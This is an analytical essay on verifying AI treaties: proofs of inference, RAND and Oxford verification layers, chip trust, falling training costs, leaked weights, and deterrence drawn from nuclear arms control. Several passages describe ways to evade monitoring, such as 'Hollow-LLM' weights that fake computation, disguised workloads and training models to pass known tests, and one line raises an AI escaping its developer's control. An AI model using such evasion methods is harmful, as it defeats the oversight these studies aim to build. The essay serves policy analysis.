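A checker can do this so quickly because the prover encodes its record of the calculation as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points, so a false record differs from the true one almost everywhere. FlashProve does its arithmetic with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. For polynomials of degree one billion, a check at one random point would miss the difference less than once in 18 billion tries. The real protocol is more complicated but relies on the same principle.

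Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that producing the proof took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt processing. This is still a big improvement on an earlier system that Song cites, which took 803 seconds to prove a result from a model with only 13 billion weights. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues sought methods that need less computation in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, because existing ones could add hundreds of seconds.

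FlashProve does not cover training. If proving a training run took 70 times as much computation as the run itself, proving the earlier example of 32,000 H100s running for 90 days would require another 2.2 million H100s for the same period, more than Colossus 2 has. Inspectors would have to ask for proofs of only a small random sample of the computation.

The proof also applies to the whole-number version of the model, whereas companies normally serve models using ordinary rounded arithmetic. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the two versions of Maverick preferred a different next token at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at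 every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers or accept a looser test.

By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request. An optional setting checks every token in the reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check whether the provider chose randomly among likely tokens as promised, and that it accepts a reply someone has cut short as if it were complete. The team proved security properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

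Solberg works on a rival system, Sable, so he has an interest in pointing out FlashProve's limits. Sable proves every token of a reply and how the provider chose it, but this takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as running the model. Each proof also leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditing open-weight models. Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random pieces of the calculation as the provider actually performed it. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong every time and still pass.

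All three systems appeared in November 2026, so outside specialists have had little time to attack them. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its products, according to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*. Developers have their own reasons to continue the work, though. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the same technique could protect them against insiders who tamper with a model in use.

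### What a proved answer leaves out

Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing its weights or hardware. But each proof covers only the reply that comes with it. The company could submit proofs for some replies and use an unapproved model for others, unless the regulator had an independent record of everything the data centre sent out.

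The gap is wider for a treaty, because a government could prove every answer that its data centre sends to customers while half of the chips trained a banned model. Song says that his own system's proofs are about possession of a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what". The same is true of FlashProve, which does not cover chips that took no part in producing the answer.

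Even a proved answer may have taken less computation than it appears to. Song describes research on "Hollow-LLM" attacks, in which a model has a large public design but its secret weights contain so many zeros or simple patterns that most of the calculation becomes trivial. An operator could enter in the register the chip-hours that a genuine model of that size would need, finish much sooner and use the remaining time for something else. Cryptographic proof can make one entry very reliable, but to find work missing from the register, inspectors still have to count the chips and measure what they do.

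### RAND's six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with others that rely on people. They consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they assume that a state might be determined to cheat. Inspectors would need to establish that:

- the operator produced its declared models and outputs as it claims;
- those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the treaty requires;
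- the declared work accounts for all the computing at known sites;
- nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

The working paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips attest to their software and log their work | Inspectors may not trust the manufacturer | Some features in use, but not secure against states |
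| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with declared work | Both sides must trust the device | Needs research and new equipment |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors check totals, while a trusted cluster re-runs samples | Operators may disguise their work | Needs research and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Could start with little preparation |
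| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Others can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. Their evidence is that they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, which is weaker evidence than a working system. The layers are also less independent than they look in the table. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would both fail if a government gave the secret work to a small group of loyal staff, and a fault in a shared design could affect many of the devices at once.

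The human layers can address all four questions without new technology. A technician who helped rewire a cluster at night, for example, knows something that a power meter can't record. But Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective any of the three human layers would be. Better lie detectors might help with interviews, although the researchers warn that governments could abuse them.

### Where RAND and Oxford agree

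The other major study from 2025 is *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Its assumptions are chosen to make the problem hard. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may need to govern even that work in detail.

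Under these assumptions, the Oxford-led report judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. It judges that they could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent now, and to a limited extent after the same five years. They could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, because the members would run the project together.

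To ease the trade-off between transparency and security, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose simple, narrow-purpose devices at each data centre and a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. As a chip worked, the equipment at the site would produce commitments to the data and calculations. The operator would later bring the real data to the neutral centre, where a program would check that it matched the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the result. The inspectors could also keep the tests secret, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain dangerous information, and an operator that knew the questions could train its model to pass them.

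According to the RAND and Oxford-led studies, states can't yet rely on devices to check a rival's computing. RAND expects the chip-based and external devices to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially, but it doesn't set a date. Scher and Thiergart say most methods need years of research, though inspectors with more access to the buildings could make up for some of the missing technology. In April 2026 Harack still expected a more complete system to take a few years.

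The three forecasts are not independent, because the Oxford-led report shares authors with both the RAND paper (Miles Brundage) and the MIRI study (Aaron Scher). The five-year estimate also depends on governments making a serious effort. FlashProve shows that progress can be quick when a well-funded company works on a problem that matters to its business, but a tamper-proof device for a foreign military data centre has no obvious commercial customer.

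### Who controls the hardware

Attestation requires an inspector to trust the company that made the chip instead of the data centre's operator. That helps if the manufacturer is independent of both sides. It does not help an American inspector at a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips, because the Chinese government could order Huawei to put a false key or a hidden function in the chips. China would have the same worry about American chips.

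Inspecting the chips would not fully rule out tampering. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip and comparing its layout with the published design, but list this as a research problem. In 2013 researchers showed that they could sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors without altering the layout, so ordinary optical inspection would not reveal the change.

China has already objected to the possibility of tracking features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A feature that one government sees as evidence of compliance can look to the other like a way to spy on its computers or switch them off. Baker and colleagues accept that this danger is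 real. They advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce a rule, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

Cryptographic proofs and Cankaya's design both largely avoid this dispute. The inspector can check the proofs on a computer of its own choosing, and under Cankaya's design neither side relies on the other's electronics. This is a good reason to develop both, even though the proofs take a lot of computation to produce and Cankaya's system exists only as a draft. The neutral data centre would need chips that both sides trusted, but far fewer of them, so governments could examine them more carefully or have each side supply its own.

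A government can also avoid all of these checks by using a site that inspectors don't know about. Chips that stopped working without regular approval would help only if they replaced the millions already in use and no country could make chips without this restriction.

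## What counting computation cannot show

Even if inspectors found every AI chip in the world and could check everything it computed, they would learn how many operations each training run took, but not what the resulting model could do. A limit on operations becomes less effective when developers find methods that need fewer of them, when people copy a finished model, or when a model gains abilities after training.

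### How fast training gets cheaper

Developers keep improving their algorithms and training data, so each year they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Researchers agree that the reduction is large, but their estimates of it differ.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

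Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. They estimated the yearly saving as follows:

annual saving = exp(Δb ÷ k) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Δb is how much the score rises in a year for a fixed amount of compute. k is how much it rises when a developer uses the same methods with about 2.7 times as much compute. The estimate of k rests on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. The estimated yearly saving in compute is a factor of 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range runs from 1, which means no saving, to 50.

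In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) asked how quickly other developers catch up with a level of capability that someone has already reached. For models from 2023 to 2025, he found the least compute that anyone had yet used to reach each level, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using weights he chose was nearly 60. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to almost 30,000, so the method is sensitive to a few unusual models. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

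The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's includes improvements made after pre-training. It also includes models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave out. Newer models may do well on the tests partly because their developers prepared them for those tests. The data are also poor because many developers don't publish how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

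The rate matters a great deal to a treaty because the savings compound. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the training run needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days at the start.

| Fall per year | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | H100s for 90 days, after three years |
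|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1, for about two weeks |

If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, the developer would still need a small data centre after three years. If it fell by a factor of 16 each year, eight chips would be enough by then, which is half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unregistered.

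The higher estimated rates probably exaggerate the threat to a treaty that works. Developers catch up quickly partly because they can copy the leader's methods or train on its model's answers. If a treaty kept everyone from reaching a new level of capability, there would be no leader at that level to learn from. The lower estimates are therefore better for judging a cap on new capabilities, and the higher estimates are better for judging how fast an existing capability will spread.

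A cap might also slow the savings in computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the best methods save more at larger scales, much of the measured progress came from building bigger models, which a treaty would stop. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10²³. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, and a cap on training would not stop developers from improving their data.

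Governments could respond by lowering the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for treaty members to meet at least once a year to review the limit. Even at the slowest of these rates, it would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same capability out of reach.

A lower limit keeps the rule meaningful but makes violations harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which parts would stop working as the limit fell. They expect inspectors to cope with chips in monitored buildings, because inspectors can check each chip or, at worst, cut the power. They also expect governments to keep track of new chips while so few factories make them. They expect efforts to find chips that are already hidden to fail first. They put the smallest site that satellites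 can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. If the hardware needed for the 90-day training run shrank threefold each year, the run would fit in a site below that size in just over a year.

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research to slow the savings. The restrictions would cover work that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. To check compliance, an international agency could interview researchers, monitor where they work and travel, and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI thinks this is feasible because few people can do the most important work. It cites David Luan, who led an Amazon research laboratory and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

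Restricting AI research would be much more intrusive than counting chips because it would put scientists under surveillance for their ideas. Inspectors also could not easily tell a forbidden improvement from ordinary computer science. Barnett (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some restrictions of this kind if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He accepts that watching human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

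### Copies of a finished model

Barnett, who works at MIRI, says a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Once the weights are public or stolen, a limit on training no longer determines who has the capability.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan, and Meta's requests to remove copies did not stop them from spreading. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to train the smallest version, but within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had it running on a laptop.

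Developers now publish much stronger models on purpose. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, still lagged behind the leading American models but was good enough to alarm officials in Washington, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The lag may have changed since Epoch's estimate, and test scores can overstate a model's ability, but a capability that only a few companies have today may be available for download within a year.

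Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model. They would fall below both the computing-speed and memory limits above which MIRI's draft treaty would require a group of chips to be registered.

The draft doesn't try to stop people from running existing models. It treats any further training of them as "post-training" and bans it above 10²³ operations. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to do that much work, so a small hidden group could substantially change a published model without breaking the limit or having to register.

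For models that are still secret, the remedy is better security. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying them would take about 12 days at one megabyte per second, the limit Scher and Thiergart considered for separating groups of chips, which gives guards more time to notice. Compressing the weights would shorten both times.

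Good security protects the developer, but a rival government cannot see that it has worked. Barnett calls proving that someone has deleted a model "an unsolved problem". Training itself creates many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save them at intervals. A developer could also try to extract the weights from its own secure hardware, which would be easier for it than for an outside thief. Inspectors could watch the developer's machines once they arrived, but they could not rule out a copy made earlier.

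### Abilities gained after training

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better on hard problems if it writes more of them. Qwen3-8B uses about two operations per weight for each token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹² operations. An answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 3 × 10¹⁴, or forty times as many. A count of training operations includes none of this, because the weights don't change.

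People can also run a model repeatedly on the same problem. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are most useful when a computer can check the results, as with code for breaking into a system. Scher cites research in which language models produced working attack code for about $24 per success. A limit on large computations would not affect attacks that cheap.

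It is harder to say how much training compute reasoning can replace. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately but only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation at inference. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models achieved roughly a tenfold saving in training compute on tests of science and mathematics questions. That saving may not carry over to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

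Developers can also train a finished model further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that this fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that teaching a model to reason at length can take similarly little compute and still improve it significantly. Developers can improve a model without any training, for example by giving it a web browser, a memory and instructions for checking its own work. MIRI's restrictions on research into training methods exclude prompting and other techniques that don't change the weights.

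Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, makes the count of operations even less informative. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of an older Google model, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to turn the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. Regulators who counted only Alpaca's final training would have recorded almost no computation.

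Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it is much better for spreading a capability than for creating one. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to make Kimi K3. Transformer points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

One possible remedy is to count more of the computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that researchers disagree over whether a limit should include post-training and inference as well as pre-training. Including them would help where a dangerous result needs a great deal of inference. Barnett notes that perhaps only large clusters could run that much inference, and that inspectors would already be watching those clusters. The machines would be as visible as before, but inspectors would have to measure all their computation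 instead of only looking for training.

Smaller amounts of inference leave no such footprint. To control them, inspectors would have to know which model was running on each small group of chips, or what people were asking it to do. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that major companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them. These methods can help a company catch a customer who is distilling its model or asking for help with a weapon. But the paper rates none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, since such a state can alter the software, disable the safeguards and keep the records from inspectors.

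Testing models directly would reveal dangers that a count of operations misses. MIRI's draft would require states to report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and hand over copies of the model on request. The agency could stop a run if it found worrying abilities. Handing over copies would also give inspectors a company's most valuable secret, unless they could test the model somewhere like the neutral data centre in the Oxford-led proposal. Barnett warns that current tests often miss important capabilities. A model that passes today may also fail after somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools, and inspectors cannot test a model that its owner has not declared.

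### Which agreements survive

An agreement to give warning of large training runs is the easiest to observe. In War on the Rocks, Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare any run above a certain size before it began but could otherwise continue developing AI. More efficient training methods weaken this agreement only to a limited extent, because states competing for the lead are likely to use the computation they save to train a better model instead of doing a smaller run. Chips still constrain the leaders. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000.

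A warning based on counting computation would miss a model made by distillation, a stolen copy or a new way of using an old model. It would also have to come before training finished. Daley notes that a state which learns of a run after the model exists has not been warned. The agreement mainly helps each government know when to expect its rival's next big advance. A country that expected a decisive and lasting lead would have little reason to sign.

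A pause on new frontier training is harder to monitor, and gets harder each year as training methods become more efficient. If the limit started at 10²⁶ operations, developers could reach the same capability with 10²⁴ after about four years with efficiency tripling each year, or after twenty months with it rising 16-fold each year. MIRI proposes starting at 10²⁴, partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A lower starting limit would stay effective for longer, but inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites from the first day.

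A pause has one great advantage over later controls. As long as the existing models are not too dangerous, people can keep using them without inspectors needing to know what they ask the models. The pause can also remain in force while inspectors improve their methods. Barnett classes a state's refusal to admit inspectors as reversible, but thinks it almost impossible to undo an advance in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model. This argument suits the organisation he belongs to, which wants governments to act soon, but the difference is real because a government can later decide to admit inspectors, while nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

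A ban on possessing a capability is the hardest of the three to verify. Inspectors would have to establish that no copy of certain weights existed anywhere, that nobody could produce the capability by fine-tuning a permitted model, and that no permitted model already had it when given the right instructions. Counting more chips would not settle any of these questions. Searching every computer might reveal any copies, but no major power is likely to allow that, and the search could still miss a memory stick in a drawer. States that want nobody to have a capability therefore have to stop the training that would first create it.

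## How much certainty a treaty needs

A government that stopped such training under a treaty would want to know that its rival had stopped too. The claim that an AI treaty can't work assumes the government would have to be nearly certain, but American governments have signed nuclear treaties on a looser standard. The Nixon and Carter administrations asked for "adequate" verification, and the Reagan administration for "effective" verification, which sounded stricter. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over missiles, told the Senate that effective verification meant the United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant Soviet violation of the INF Treaty early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit.

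This standard lets small violations go unnoticed. How large a violation must be before it matters depends partly on what the other side has in reserve. In 2010 Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, told senators that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating under New START. He credited the inspections and America's own forces, many of which would survive an attack. Extra warheads would not have helped Russia find American submarines at sea.

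Negotiators of a limit on AI training would also have to decide what counts as a significant violation. Daley, in War on the Rocks, asks how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Governments could make late detection less dangerous by keeping enough chips to resume training within weeks of discovering a violation, but their rivals would see those chips as a way to break out of the treaty.

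### The arithmetic of deterrence

Inspections can also prevent violations, since a government that expects inspectors to catch it may decide not to cheat. It has good reason to comply if:

p × C > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance that others detect the violation in time to respond. C is what the government loses if they do, such as the benefits of the treaty and its trade with the other side. G is what it gains if they don't. When C and G are equal, any chance above 50 per cent is enough. Coe and Vaynman's condition is more complete because it also covers secret efforts that fail, but this version makes it easier to see how useful a set of inspections is.

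Suppose inspectors have six ways of looking for a violation, the number of layers in RAND's proposal, and each has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. The 30 per cent is hypothetical, because nobody has measured the real figures. If the six checks are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁶ ≈ 88 per cent

This result depends heavily on the layers being independent, and RAND's are only partly so. If the three that rely on people always succeed or fail together, and so do the three that rely on devices, the inspectors have in effect only two checks and a 51 per cent chance. If all six succeed or fail together, the chance is back to 30 per cent.

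Inspectors also have more chances to notice a training run the longer it lasts. The run in the earlier example took 90 days, or about 13 weeks. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of noticing it each week, they have about a 75 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹³) of noticing it before it ends. But a discovery in the last week would probably come too late to stop the run. If other governments need four weeks to respond, only the first nine weeks count, and the chance falls to 61 per cent.

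A cheater with more chips could finish sooner. A site the size of Colossus 2 would need only two days for the same run, which would reduce the chance of detection to about 3 per cent at the same weekly rate. But monitors would be much more likely to know about a site that large beforehand, so using more chips to shorten the run would make the site harder to hide.

The formula gives the largest gain that each level of detection would deter:

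| Hypothetical monitoring | Chance of detection in time | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Six checks that fail together | 30% | 0.4 × C |
| Six checks in two linked groups | 51% | 1 × C |
| 10% a week, response takes four weeks | 61% | 1.6 × C |
| 10% a week, immediate response | 75% | 2.9 × C |
| Six independent checks | 88% | 7.5 × C |

If a secret success gave a government a permanent advantage over its rival, G might be 100 times C. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 99 per cent, and none of these systems comes close. So the sceptics are right to demand near-certainty if governments believe that whoever wins the AI race wins for good. President Trump has suggested that he believes this. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he told reporters on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins." His administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".

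The real gain may be much smaller. A rival with nuclear weapons could still retaliate against a country with better AI, and the winner might lose control of its AI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, includes this loss of control in a mathematical model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each state first chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In every later period until AGI arrives, it complies, races openly or cheats in secret. Fear of a catastrophe that would harm both states deters some cheating, but only detection deters a state that cheats to reach AGI first.

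The model also implies that verification deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish it. Suppose a treaty is worth one unit a year to each state and a discovered violation ends it. By the simpler formula, with a 75 per cent chance of detection, the prospect of ten more years of the treaty would deter cheating for gains up to about 29 units, while the prospect of one more year would deter it only for gains below 3. RAND therefore recommends that states arrange early to link what each of them gets after AGI to how it behaved beforehand.

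Root (2026) reaches a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which begins with a game that the United States and China play only once. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Because neither country can punish cheating in a later round, this starting point describes a world without verification better than it predicts what verification could achieve.

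### Three inspections or seven

The formula doesn't determine the values of G and C, and governments have disagreed sharply about how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. It had reduced its request from as many as 20 visits a year to seven, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three.

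Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments recorded 60 doubtful events in a year and that six of them were secret tests. The formula used earlier for overloaded missiles gives three random inspections a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven a 52 per cent chance. Seven is better, but seismology can't show that 52 per cent is acceptable and 27 per cent is not. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

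The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a deal. American critics of a full ban had feared that the Soviet Union would conduct a few underground tests in secret. In August 1963 the two sides and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspectors were not needed. It left underground testing legal, and the two superpowers went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests.

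A longer argument was about muffled explosions. In 1959 physicists at RAND calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity would shake the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. The United States tried this in Mississippi in 1966 by exploding a small nuclear device in a salt cavity left by an earlier test. The seismic signal was about 70 times weaker, which would make a 1,000-ton explosion look like one of about 14 tons.

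A country could muffle an underground nuclear test, but it would have to find suitable rock, dig an enormous hole without attracting attention and keep radioactive gas from escaping. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could do all of this, and considered any remaining chance of evasion reason enough to reject a treaty. Supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what the cheat would risk. Critics were still citing muffled tests in October 1999, when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48.

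The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied these disputes in her book *The Politics of Verification* (1999). Daley says she argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinions, because instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some use real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike for other reasons. Some doubts are justified, however. American officials worried too little about Soviet biological weapons in 1972, and tougher critics would have been right.

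### Why the standard can keep rising

Daley expects the same contest over any limit on computing power and thinks AI would make it worse. He describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying.

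For example, China might worry that hourly power readings from its data centres would reveal when its laboratories were training new models, and offer monthly totals instead. American inspectors could not tell a short secret training run from a busy month using those totals. Senators might respond by demanding inspectors inside the buildings, which China would find more threatening than the hourly readings.

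Better AI could speed up the loop, because inspectors could use it to infer secrets as well as find violations. A government would have to consider what a rival could learn by analysing old records with future systems. More efficient training methods would also give critics new reasons to call the agreed limit obsolete.

Lawfare recommends cryptographic proofs as one way to weaken the link between inspection and spying. Daley agrees that such a proof can limit what inspectors learn, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and their intelligence agencies could still combine the result with what they know from other sources. He proposes that the governments agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent specialists repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty. Critics could still object, but they would find it harder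 to invent a new technical requirement whenever a deal was close.

Joint experiments have helped to settle such a dispute before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because the two countries' rocks carried shock waves differently, so outsiders could not accurately measure the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Greatly improved relations also contributed to the agreement, but the experiments show that more access does not always lead to more suspicion.

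### Would only one side comply?

Dodge and Hochberg think that a treaty would be lopsided whatever the standard. They argue that American courts and regulators would make companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that companies in China did not. They believe China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because, being behind, it would gain from slowing everyone else down. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, similarly claims that an agreement nobody could verify would slow down only the United States.

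Because the American and Chinese legal systems differ, an American company that received a secret order to break a treaty could go to court, and its employees could talk to the press with much less danger than Chinese employees could. China could therefore learn more about American compliance without inspectors than the United States could learn about China's. This gives Washington good reason to insist on strong verification, but less reason to reject a treaty that provides it.

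Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are mixed. They compare China to Germany after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army. But they also say that the other countries knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to act. That is a failure of enforcement, which would be just as serious for a treaty about something easy to see. Their other example is the Soviet Union, which cheated massively on the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspectors. It also destroyed its banned missiles under the INF Treaty, which had inspectors.

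They add that American institutions ruled out any cheating by the United States. But the United States secretly built a plant in Nevada to produce germs for defensive research, which suggests that other governments might want to verify American compliance themselves.

Several writers answer that distrust makes verification more useful. The essay *if you can't trust then verify* cites the Americans who watched the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and argues that checking let the two countries keep a treaty without trusting each other. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares secretly starting a training run under inspection to taking off without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is persuasive for data centres that inspectors already visit, but they would not be watching a hidden one.

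Panda and McKeon object to the standard such arguments assume. They advise against designing verification around the worst case, although governments naturally consider it when a technology is dangerous. The IAEA, for example, uses a looser standard by focusing on significant quantities of nuclear material. Panda and McKeon consider domestic and international politics the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification and expect the same for AI. Their advice does not address the possibility of a decisive gain, where the worst case matters most.

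Another question is whether China could control its own companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that China has built a flexible system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models. Beijing could use this system to enforce a limit if it wanted to, but the system reveals little about how China would treat a secret government laboratory. According to RAND, a state can't prove its compliance to others until it can see what its own industry is doing. By that standard, the United States would also need better oversight of its industry, because its scheme for government access to new models is voluntary.

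How much China could gain by cheating depends on how far behind it starts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work so closely. ChinaTalk concludes that even without an agreement, the United States could slow down and lose less of its lead than many people expect.

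A secret Chinese project during a pause would therefore have relatively few chips and no new American models to learn from, so a sudden Chinese victory is less likely in the first year or so. Over a long pause, though, even a slow secret project could overtake an American industry that had stopped.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

The agreements between Washington and Beijing so far require almost no verification. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to the White House, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to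 exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can share a testing method without revealing how their own models performed.

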